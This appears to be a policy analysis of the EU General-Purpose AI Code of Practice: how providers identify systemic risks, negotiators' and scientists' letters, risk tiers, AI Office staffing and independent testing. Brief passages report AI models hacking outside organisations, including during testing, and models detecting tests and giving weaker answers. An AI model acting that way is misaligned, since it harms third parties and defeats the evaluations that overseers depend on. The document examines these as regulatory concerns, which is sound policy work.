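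But the clause does not settle which risks are specific to advanced capabilities, and the Chairs' choices look inconsistent. They kept manipulation on the compulsory list and removed discrimination, although Hacker and colleagues mention both, along with hallucinations, as harms that may not be specific to the most advanced models. Systems much simpler than chatbots have manipulated people. The Chairs dealt with this by describing the kind of manipulation that depends on advanced capabilities, such as persuasion tailored to a person over a long conversation. They could have described discrimination similarly, for example as bias in a model that screens job applicants for thousands of employers at once. Their second draft had gone some way towards this. The Act therefore allowed a narrower list but did not require the Chairs to leave discrimination off.

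CDT rejected the reading altogether. It objected that a model would first have to qualify for the systemic class, and the provider would then have to find that the risk to rights itself came from high-impact capabilities. CDT thought the first test should be enough. It relied on recital 111, in which the European Union expects thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This argument is rather weak, since a threshold can predict that a model will pose some systemic risk without making every risk from that model systemic.

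CDT's argument about reach is more persuasive. A modest bias in a model that underlies thousands of products can do more harm than a severe bias in a model that hardly anyone uses, and CDT pointed out that the Act treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But under Article 3(65), reach only helps explain why a risk has a significant impact. The risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

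### The letter from the Act's negotiators

Eight people signed the negotiators' letter to Virkkunen of 25 March 2025. Five were sitting members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right, the centre-left, the liberals and the Greens. Two were former members, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency. In a passage that Fortune quotes, the signatories called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret and narrow an agreed legal text through a code of practice. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

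The negotiators feared, for example, that a provider might adopt more extreme political positions, facilitate election manipulation or restrict access to information, which could disrupt Europe's economy and democracy. They insisted that making it voluntary to address these risks had never been the intention of the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a law.

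The negotiators are good witnesses to what they meant. But they were not writing on behalf of Parliament or the Council, and a court would give more weight to the text those institutions adopted than to what some negotiators recalled nine months later. The letter is also weakest in its treatment of that text. The negotiators quoted the part of Article 3(65) that lists public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but left out the opening words about high-impact capabilities, and so never answered the Chairs' main argument. They made three other arguments instead.

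#### Confusing models with risks

The negotiators argued that the Chairs had taken the test for classifying models and applied it to risks. Article 51 determines which models fall into the systemic-risk class, based on their capabilities or reach. Once a model is in the class, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights.

The two questions are separate, which answers the worry that almost every model would end up in the systemic class. A provider could be required to assess privacy only after its model had qualified on other grounds. However, the Chairs did not need to rely on Article 51, because the definition of systemic risk also refers to high-impact capabilities.

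The negotiators' point is much stronger for models that the Commission designates because of their reach. Suppose the Commission puts a model with only average abilities in the systemic class because a chatbot built on it has tens of millions of European users. If the provider has to assess only the risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, it may have almost nothing to assess, and the designation would achieve little. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect. But Hacker and colleagues think even the criteria in the annex remain tied to the definition and its focus on the most advanced models. If they are right, the inconsistency is in the Act, and the drafters of a voluntary code could not have removed it.

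#### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The negotiators also drew an analogy with the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess four groups of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. A platform cannot leave out fundamental rights by arguing that simpler websites also violate them. The negotiators argued that the risks of a designated AI model are likewise inherently significant and don't need to be narrowed further by severity or significance.

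This comparison does little to support their case, because they were arguing against a test of significance, while the Chairs relied mainly on a test of specificity. It may even help the Chairs, because it shows that EU legislators knew how to write a compulsory list of rights risks and chose a different kind of definition for AI models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* notes that the DSA does not restrict systemic risk to the "most advanced" platforms. It considers the DSA's approach better, but concludes that the EU should reform the AI Act, not that the Act already means the same thing. In the AI Act, "specific" describes the risk, whereas in Article 34 of the DSA it describes the assessment, which a platform must tailor to its own services.

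The negotiators could have made a better argument from recital 118 of the AI Act. If a model is built into a very large platform that already manages risks under the DSA, its provider is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This makes sense only if the two laws cover some of the same risks, and the risks listed in the DSA are mostly to rights, elections and well-being. The legislators therefore seem to have assumed that at least some of these could be systemic risks of AI models.

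#### The case law on essential rules

In a footnote, the negotiators cited settled case law that the EU legislature must lay down the essential rules on a subject itself rather than delegate them. In the judgment they quoted, C-355/10, the Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on the surveillance of the EU's sea borders because it contained political choices that belonged in legislation.

The principle is sound, but it applies awkwardly to the Code. The Council's decision was a binding legal act, whereas the Code binds only companies that choose to sign it and leaves Article 55 of the Act in force. According to the Code's stated objectives, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. If the Code is narrower than the Act, the natural legal consequence is that adherence is an inadequate way to demonstrate compliance,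 not that the Chairs have unlawfully changed the law.

The argument was less far-fetched in March 2025 than it looks now, because the Commission could still have given the Code general validity through an implementing act. That would have brought the Code closer to the kind of measure that the Court had annulled. But the argument also counts against the negotiators. If "specific" is an essential part of the definition, drafters who ignored it would also have rewritten the law, by widening it.

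#### The replies

Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, told Fortune that the United States was applying pressure, but that it would be "very naive" to expect that concessions would satisfy the Trump administration. He and other negotiators had met AI Office experts on the day they sent the letter, and he came away thinking the Code could still improve. Marietje Schaake, one of the Chairs and a former member of the European Parliament, acknowledged the strong language about the law's scope and said the Chairs would keep talking to everyone involved. The Commission waited to see the final draft before taking a position.

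### How providers identify risks under the final Code

In the final safety chapter, the Chairs dropped the third draft's appendix of risks "for potential consideration". Measure 2.1, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, instead requires providers to use two methods to identify systemic risks.

One route is for the provider to search for risks, beginning with a list of those that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It has to base the list on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Article 3(65) lists the same five interests. The appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes. It also names CSAM and NCII as examples of illegal or otherwise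 harmful content.

When compiling this list, the provider must consider research and other information that does not concern a particular model, what it knows about its own and similar models, and serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose. If the AI Office warned of a new kind of discrimination, for example, a signatory would have to consider the warning.

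Next, the provider analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list. Appendix 1.2.1 sets out three "essential characteristics", all from Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Appendix 1.2.2 adds contributing characteristics that are not essential, such as growing with a model's capabilities or reach, materialising quickly, or being hard to reverse.

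One of these contributing characteristics, that the risk increases with capabilities, helps clarify the word "specific". Because this characteristic is only contributing, the essential link to high-impact capabilities presumably requires something more, though the Chairs do not explain what.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including discriminatory bias, the number of people who use the model, and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Based on this analysis, the provider decides which risks on its list are systemic, and it can drop the others.

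The other route needs no such analysis, because Appendix 1.4 lists four specified risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues call this a "mandatory floor", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the four as risks that providers must always assess. The Chairs have in effect already decided that these risks meet the definition, so a provider cannot avoid them by arguing that they are not specific to advanced models.

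However a risk is identified, the provider must write scenarios for it, analyse it, and decide whether it is acceptable before going ahead with the model. The Code's rules are still stricter for the four specified risks, for which the provider must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, the provider should do the same, but it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

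### Two examples

#### Help with biological weapons

Suppose a company wants to release a new language model that is above the computing threshold and might help someone make a dangerous virus. The company has to assess this risk because it is on the list in Appendix 1.4, even if the company points out that older models also answer questions about virology.

The company then writes a scenario. For example, a person who has studied some biology at university might use the model to solve problems in a home laboratory. The company gathers information from the literature and past incidents, and tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. One option is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

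The company also needs tiers, such as one for a model that only repeats textbook knowledge and a higher one for a model that measurably helps novices with the difficult steps. The Code does not prescribe these tiers, but the company must justify its choice, leave a safety margin, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot release the model as it is. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or restrict access, and would then have to assess the risk again.

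#### Non-consensual intimate images

Now suppose that the company's model can also edit photographs, and that users might get it to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The company has to draw on the appendix's example of non-consensual intimate imagery when it compiles its list of risks. This is harder to avoid because the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers, and the example follows that word in the appendix. A company whose model produced only text could reasonably say that such images could not come from it, but this company should put the risk on its list.

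The company then considers the essential characteristics. The images could spread at scale, since many apps might use the model. They might also have a significant impact on the market because they harm fundamental rights, although the company could dispute this. The easiest way for the company to drop the risk is to argue that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Small, freely available image generators can already produce fake nudes from a photograph, so the company can say that its advanced model adds nothing essential to the problem. If that is right, NCII is not a systemic risk of this model, and the company may lawfully leave it out of the rest of the process. The company then does not have to write a scenario, test whether safeguards against such images work, or take any measures against them under the safety chapter.

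Leaving the risk out would also be consistent with the Act, because Article 55 uses the same definition of systemic risk. The company would still have to comply with other laws on such images.

The AI Office could argue against the company that an advanced model might turn one photograph into a realistic video, follow detailed instructions from people with no technical skill, and do this for millions of users. The harm is also fast and hard to reverse, and both count as contributing characteristics. In a recital, signatories recognise that in cases of doubt they should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk. These points make it harder to drop NCII with a one-line explanation. But the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it is unclear how much worse an advanced model would have to make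 the problem to meet that requirement.

### What changed from the third draft

| | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Place of rights risks | Appendix of risks "for potential consideration" | One of five types of risk, with examples that signatories "will draw upon" |
| Risks the provider must consider | Those it can reasonably foresee | Those that could stem from the model and be systemic |
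| Condition for keeping a rights risk | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Specific to high-impact capabilities, with significant market impact and the ability to spread at scale |
| Risks that every provider must assess | Four | The same four |
| Acceptance criteria for other risks | Criteria, but no tiers | Tiers, unless they are unsuitable |
| Democratic processes | In the appendix of other risks | Among the examples, and in the description of harmful manipulation |

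The final text has stricter rules for how providers identify risks. Providers can no longer treat risks to rights as a list of options they may choose from. They must compile their own list using evidence from outside the company, and Torchio and Goodger (2025) note in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that they must document the process. This partly meets the request civil society groups made in March that providers investigate their models for risks instead of picking them from a list.

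The change to the entry on manipulation also helps the objectors. Neither the third draft's entry nor the final one mentions elections by name, but the final entry covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. The Chairs wrote that the capabilities behind such manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. A provider that tests its model for harmful manipulation now has a clear reason to consider political persuasion.

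However, the condition that allowed providers to drop rights risks, a link to high-impact capabilities, has hardly changed and is now the first essential characteristic. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. A provider that reads the word "specific" strictly could assess the same four risks under either text, although the final text would require it to do more work first and document its reasons better.

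The Commission largely determines how strict a view providers can take. Signatories recognise that they must interpret the chapter in line with guidance from the AI Office. If the Commission issued the enforcement priorities that the Chairs requested on the day of publication, providers could more easily drop rights risks without any change to the Code. Guidance that treated a risk as specific whenever advanced models made it substantially worse would make rights risks harder to drop.

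### Reactions to the final list

Most of the objectors who commented on the new list saw it as an improvement. Benifei told the IAPP that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, and that providers had obtained "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. But he also signed a letter with four other members of the European Parliament who still thought that the Code narrowed the Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, complained instead that the Code went beyond the Act's scope, in a press release that the IAPP cites.

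Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* is among the most positive responses. The non-profit, which took part in all four working groups, welcomed the broader range of risks in the final Code, including those to fundamental rights. It also asked for more guidance on identifying systemic risks. Such guidance would be useful because, as the example of intimate images shows, two honest providers could follow the same steps and reach different conclusions.

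WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed a "clearer, more comprehensive approach" to defining systemic risk, and the inclusion of threats to democratic integrity and human rights. In March, WITNESS had called the definition too narrow and too easy to circumvent. It remained concerned that private-sector interests had come before civil society's requests for stronger protection of fundamental rights.

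ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, goes further in its praise. It wrote in *GPAI Code of Practice* that the final text had removed the distinction between "selected" and "other" risks and no longer treated fundamental rights as secondary. Torchio and Goodger, writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, also concluded that the final version did not distinguish between systemic risks. Both overstate the change. The old labels are gone, but every signatory must assess the four risks in Appendix 1.4, whereas it must assess a risk to fundamental rights only if it first finds that risk to be systemic.

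ALLAI mainly criticised what happens after a provider identifies a risk. It objected to the idea that any systemic risk could be "acceptable", and above all to letting companies decide which ones are. It is hard to see how the Code could avoid the idea altogether, because the Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and mitigation rarely reduces a risk to zero. The complaint about who decides is stronger, since a company that has spent heavily on a model has an obvious interest in finding its risks acceptable. ALLAI proposed that providers at least have to show what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite its risks.

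Legal scholars were divided. Gasiola, in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), called the Code a "promising step forward" and described the four specified risks as a default list. But Gasiola's account of the definition, like the negotiators' letter, leaves out the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues paid much more attention to that requirement and were less optimistic. They called the outcome a compromise for now and noted that the list of specified risks hardly mentions fundamental rights. They thought the word "specific" cast doubt on whether bias and discrimination count, perhaps only because of poor drafting, but that this would be hard to fix without amending the Act. They expected the Commission to focus, at least at first, on the four specified risks and to leave discrimination mostly to the rules for high-risk products.

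Torchio and Goodger wanted the AI Office to add discrimination to the list of systemic risks when it next reviews the Code, in 2027 at the latest. Non-discrimination is already among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so their proposal would make a difference only if the AI Office added discrimination to the specified risks in Appendix 1.4.

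## The letters from AI scientists and Nobel laureates

The rights groups and the Act's negotiators argued mainly about which risks belonged in the Code. The AI scientists who wrote to the Chairs in early 2025 and to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen that June were more concerned with what a company must do once it finds a dangerous capability, and with whether the regulator could keep up. They asked for independent testing, limits on risk, a way to update the Code, and many more staff at the AI Office. The final Code forbids signatories to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it lets each company decide which risks are acceptable. In mid-2026 the AI Office's safety unit was still less than half the size the scientists had wanted.

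### The letter to the Chairs

Around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Pulse-Z reported that a coalition concerned with AI safety had written to the Chairs. Its best-known member was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. The Chairs' second draft was then under discussion, and the coalition wanted them to

- make independent checks of models mandatory;
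- allow more time to examine risky models before anyone uses them;
- set clear levels beyond which a model is too dangerous to use;
- create ways of dealing with risks that nobody has thought of yet.

One signatory argued that these changes would bring the Code into line with the best expert advice on identifying and managing risks.

Pulse-Z paraphrases the demands, so some details are unclear, such as whether the coalition wanted the extra time for a company's own testers, outside assessors or the AI Office. The second draft already asked providers to define tiers for every risk they identified, so the scientists who demanded clear levels presumably wanted the Code itself to set the limits, since a company could set its own limits too high.

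Meta and Google, by contrast, criticised the draft before the summit, and companies argued that it demanded more than the AI Act does. Karine Caunes of Digihumanism replied that the Code was supposed to go further than the law. That reply is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, and it probably helped the companies' case more than it hurt it.

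### The letter to von der Leyen

By 25 June 2025 the drafting was almost over, and the second letter mainly defended the Code. Its more than 40 signatories again included Russell, along with the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won for work on neural networks. According to CADE, a digital policy project, they described the Code as proportionate and carefully crafted. ALLAI's *Open Letter* explains that they wrote so late because lobbyists were making a final push to water down or derail the text.

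Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, described how that push worked. Some people in the EU measured the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, so a company could win concessions by threatening not to. Meta announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures. This was a fair point at the time, but the 2026 amendments removed the option of giving a code general validity.

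#### Less testing

The signatories' main reason for urgency was that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" when releasing models, in the words CAIDP quotes. They warned that providers were doing this as the models became more capable and more dangerous. Neither CAIDP nor CADE names a company or a release that fell short, so their accounts do not show how widespread the problem was. If the signatories were right, this is a good argument for written commitments, because a company that tests voluntarily can cut the testing short when a competitor is about to launch. Doing so is harder after promising the regulator a full assessment.

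The signatories also argued that the Code would impose little burden, because most of its obligations would apply to only five to fifteen companies and overlapped with what the industry already did. They presented the Code as a minimum that would reduce companies' liability, give them legal certainty and encourage other businesses to adopt AI. In March, the rights groups had treated the overlap with industry practice as a defect. The two positions are compatible if companies are cutting back on those practices, because even a code based only on existing practice would stop them from doing less.

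#### The burden on smaller firms

The signatories wrote that weakening the rules "shifts the burden of AI Act compliance to startups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). The rights groups had made a similar point in March about downstream companies. For example, if a large company has not checked how easily users can get round its model's safeguards, every start-up that builds on the model has to do the check itself, with less money.

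This argument is strong for flaws that carry over into ordinary products, such as bias, leaks of personal data and weak safeguards, but much weaker for the most extreme risks. The maker of a medical chatbot is unlikely to test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, whatever the Code requires. A weak Code would probably leave such testing undone instead of shifting it to start-ups.

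Catelijne Muller, the president of ALLAI, signed the letter and rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation. Muller compared AI developers who say they cannot innovate within rules to carmakers who say they cannot build a car if it must have brakes. The comparison works against companies that object to all rules, but many of the companies' complaints were about particular measures.

#### Three demands and a disputed complaint

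The signatories made three demands, according to CADE. They wanted mandatory third-party testing of models with systemic risk, and a mechanism for keeping the Code up to date, with a separate emergency procedure for imminent, large-scale threats. They also wanted the Commission to recruit experts from around the world and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the wider AI Office team to 200, about as many as enforce the Digital Services Act.

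CADE also reports that the coalition criticised the March draft for making "fundamental rights impact assessments" optional. This complaint was probably CAIDP's own. CAIDP's account of the letter presents it as a warning from CAIDP, as a participant in the drafting, separate from the coalition's arguments. CAIDP had also used almost the same words in its comments on the third draft, writing that the requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act", and none of the three demands concerns rights. CADE's wording is also inaccurate, because a fundamental rights impact assessment is a separate duty in the Act.

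### Scientists and rights groups

Laura Caroli, who had helped write the Act, sorted the civil society participants into three camps in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis of the second draft for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The first, which Caroli called effective altruists or long-termists, wanted strong safety rules for the most advanced models because of existential risks, such as human extinction. The second, consumer and human rights organisations, cared more about privacy and other rights in the shorter term. The third, rights holders, wanted to know what copyrighted material companies had used.

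The scientists' demands are closest to those of the first camp, but not all the signatories fit that camp. CAIDP was among the harshest critics of optional rights assessments, and Muller mentioned discrimination before manipulation or surveillance when explaining why rules were needed.

The main difference is that the scientists asked for better procedures, while the rights groups asked for a longer list of risks. The Chairs could have granted every request in the scientists' two letters without obliging any company to test for discrimination. They could also have put discrimination back on the compulsory list and still let each company run the tests alone and decide for itself when the results were good enough.

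CEPA's *Europe's AI Act Stumbles Out of the Gate* identifies outside testing as a key dispute in early 2025, with many academics and civil society organisations on the same side against industry.

Both groups also wanted companies to look beyond a fixed list of risks. The scientists were concerned that a new model may have abilities its developers did not expect, and a biased model may look fine until somebody tests it for bias. After the final Code came out, WITNESS asked the Commission to involve civil society and academics in updating it. WITNESS also supported calls to update the three chapters separately, almost as three codes. This would suit the scientists too, since the Commission could revise the safety chapter quickly without reopening the argument about copyright.

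### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

The final Code sets no maximum level of danger for models. Under Measure 4.1 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each provider defines its own risk tiers and explains how it uses them to decide whether systemic risks are acceptable, both individually and together.

The third draft, which had tiers of unacceptable risk, was closer to what the scientists wanted. The final text does not require the tier that a model has not yet reached to be a stopping point. If a later model reaches that tier, the company has to define another one above it. "Dilution" is a fair description of this change, although the final Code also extends tiers to more risks than the third draft did.

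A firmer rule follows in Measure 4.2. A provider may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must

- keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary;
- add safeguards against misuse or theft;
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

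The rule applies to development and use as well as release, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

For example, a company's best model might be able to speed up a skilled hacker's work, and the company might have defined a higher tier for a model that can break into a well-defended network without help. If its next model does this in testing and the company's criteria make the risk unacceptable, the company cannot release the model as planned. It could offer the model only to vetted security firms, block suspicious requests and reassess the risk. If it then judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can go ahead, even though the model is just as capable as before.

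There is a good case for this flexibility, because a model that anyone can download is much more dangerous than the same model behind strict access controls, and a fixed limit on capabilities would apply equally to both. But the outcome depends on how well the company judges its own safeguards when it has a finished model and competitors to worry about.

The Code limits that discretion. The company has to leave a safety margin for tests that missed some of what the model can do, for later improvements in its capabilities, and for users who get round the safeguards. In its Model Report, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also disclose whether anyone outside the company, including a government, had a say in the decision, though it does not have to give anyone a say.

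### More time, and risks that nobody expected

The Code does little to guarantee the AI Office time to examine a model before release. A provider must confirm its Safety and Security Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and after that has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A new signatory could therefore hand over its framework only about a week before release. The provider must also create a Model Report before release, but Commitment 7, which introduces the report, sets no minimum number of days between the two.

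Each provider's framework forecasts when its models will reach a higher tier, which should at least give the AI Office early warning of dangerous models. The provider must also run lighter tests during development, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

The scientists got more of what they asked for on unforeseen risks. Companies must include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviour and unplanned abilities. They must also monitor a model after release, for example by collecting users' reports, offering rewards for finding flaws, or watching public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories recognise the precautionary principle where science does not yet allow a complete assessment.

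Companies have to do open-ended testing only as part of analysing risks they have already identified. A tester exploring a model's hacking skills may well find something new, but nobody has to explore areas where the company sees no systemic risk. Monitoring after release is more likely to fill that gap, when people are already using the model.

### Updating the Code

The Chairs of the safety chapter supported the scientists' second and third demands on the day the Code came out. In a closing statement summarised in MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025), they asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. They suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. Independent experts and others would contribute, but the reviews need not be as thorough as the nine months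 of drafting. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, "but only in very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on applying the Code to new developments.

The first regular review has not yet happened. Torchio and Goodger expected it by 2027, which fits the two-year interval the Chairs proposed. The Commission does not appear to have created an emergency procedure.

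Companies' own frameworks can change faster than the Code. Signatories must check every 12 months whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them, or sooner if they have reason to think something is wrong. According to CSIS, the first draft also required a yearly check, but the Chairs tightened this to every six months in the second draft before loosening it again. Caroli had questioned such deadlines because the Act does not contain them, and thought missing one should not lead to a fine.

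Two incidents in July 2026 show how much the existing text can cover. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, which Stan (2026) identifies in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. These incidents fit two risks that every signatory already has to assess, cyber offence and loss of control. The Code also says that serious incidents involving "similar models" may be a reason to reassess a framework, so competitors may have to check their own safeguards after one company's accident. The case for emergency updates is stronger for a danger that fits none of the four specified risks.

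### Staff at the AI Office

The Chairs wrote that they shared the view "recently put forward by a group of AI experts", almost certainly in the June letter, that the safety unit should have 100 staff and the full team implementing the Act should have 200. They praised the people the AI Office had already hired, but wrote that there were too few of them and that they were always working to urgent deadlines. As a result, it was nobody's job to follow the latest AI research and think about what it meant for the AI Office. The Chairs wanted a foresight unit to do this.

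The Chairs also thought that ordinary EU recruitment would not attract the right people. Their model was the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It recruited them by hiring quickly, paying technical staff much more than is usual in government, and approaching candidates directly, including on trips to California. The Chairs also recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

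| Staff | Demand in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety unit | 100 | 36 (Stan), or over 40 (Agence Europe) |
| Safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance | No separate figure | 71 (Politis) |
| Whole AI Office | 200 | Over 140 (Agence Europe) |

Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave the highest figures when answering a question from Polish MEP Piotr Müller about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that she also said most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

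The total of 140 makes the AI Office look closer than it is to the Chairs' target of 200 people implementing the Act. In its total for AI Office staff, the European Commission counts administrative assistants and units such as "Excellence in AI and Robotics", whose main job is presumably not to supervise model providers. The 71 people in the two units that Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes are probably a better comparison, although other units may do some of this work.

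The Commission expects about 40 more posts in those two units during 2027, according to Politis. McNeil's figure of 38 additional people may refer to the same posts. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have only about 80 staff. Politis says that unit focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so expanding it would serve the scientists' priorities more than the rights groups'.

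Whether 40 people are enough also depends on how many companies they supervise. With the five to fifteen providers the Chairs had in mind, the safety unit would have roughly three to eight people for each. If the computing threshold stays the same and hundreds of models pass it, the same staff could review most of them only briefly. This is one reason the Chairs' requests for more staff and a narrower scope should be considered together.

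Outside experts have since raised their demands. In September 2026, AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) described an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the Commission's team to grow from 36 staff to 160 by 2030. Until it grows, AI Founders expects the Commission to act mostly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement was continuing. Russell and Yoshua Bengio also signed a letter that, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia, calls on the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk.

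## Independent testing of models

The independent checks that the AI scientists demanded had been in dispute since the Code's first draft. In November 2024 the Chairs proposed outside testing before release for every model with systemic risk. A month later, after companies objected, the Chairs limited it to certain cases. The final Code again requires outside testing, with two exceptions, but the testers now examine only the model, not how the company manages risk.

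### Why the objectors wanted outside testers

A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and interprets the results, often with a launch date approaching. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) compared this to setting and marking your own exam. They named Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as cases in which profit had undermined honest internal checks. They thought the problem was worse for AI models because testers have so much freedom in choosing their methods.

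A company testing whether its model can help with a cyberattack could ask the model once and record a refusal. That result would be accurate but misleading, because the testers would probably find out much more if they spent weeks rephrasing the request, giving the model better tools and letting it try again.

Soder and Oueslati also argued for independent testing on commercial grounds. A large carmaker can insist that its suppliers have their parts certified, but a start-up that builds on an AI model usually has to accept the provider's terms or do without the model. With independent test results, the start-up would at least know how robust the model is.

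Outside testers need adequate access to a model as well as permission to test it. Most users reach a model through an API, an interface that passes requests to the company's servers and returns the answers. A tester with only this "black-box" access may learn that the model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but not what it would tell someone who got around the refusal. To find that out, the tester needs a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. "White-box" access lets testers inspect the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access lets them inspect some of these. Testers also benefit from seeing the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, because it may show that the model detected the test and gave weaker answers as a result.

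Testers also need time. A few days are enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones or follow up a surprising result. If testers cannot publish what they find, the company can advertise only the good results.

### The expert survey

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reported strong support for outside testing. It came out on the same day as the Code's first draft. The researchers invited 303 experts to a survey, and 76 replied. They chose people for their publications, senior roles or conference work in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN risks, or discrimination and bias. The experts rated 27 safety measures on a five-point scale, separately for four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety,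 and harmful discrimination.

Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% of respondents agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. Almost two-thirds included these audits among the ten measures they would combine. Support covered discrimination as well as weapons, so it extended beyond the risks that most concern AI safety researchers.

But the sample leaned towards people likely to favour audits. About 80% of respondents worked at universities or non-profits. Only six (7.9%) worked in industry, which had made up 17.2% of those invited. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and another of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright. According to the paper, the research began before Bommasani took that role and was unrelated to it.

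A more important limitation is that the researchers told respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out properly, and a capable regulator would supervise them. The survey therefore shows that these experts expected good audits to work, but it does not show that enough good auditors exist, which the companies doubted. Although 98% considered audits technically feasible, feasible audits still need qualified people to run them. In written comments, some respondents also worried about the lack of standard methods and about auditors' independence and expertise.

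### The requirement in the three drafts

The first draft required providers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The AI news site The Decoder pointed out that the AI Act does not provide for such outside audits. The Chairs did not say how much testing was sufficient or who counted as an appropriate evaluator, and they asked participants when outside assessment might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

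The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a narrower and more precise rule. A provider needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not provide "sufficient evidence" that its model posed no additional risk compared with models already on the EU market, or if it had "insufficient relevant internal expertise or information", for instance because the assessment required secret information about national security. If it needed an assessor but could not find a qualified one after a good-faith search, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report.

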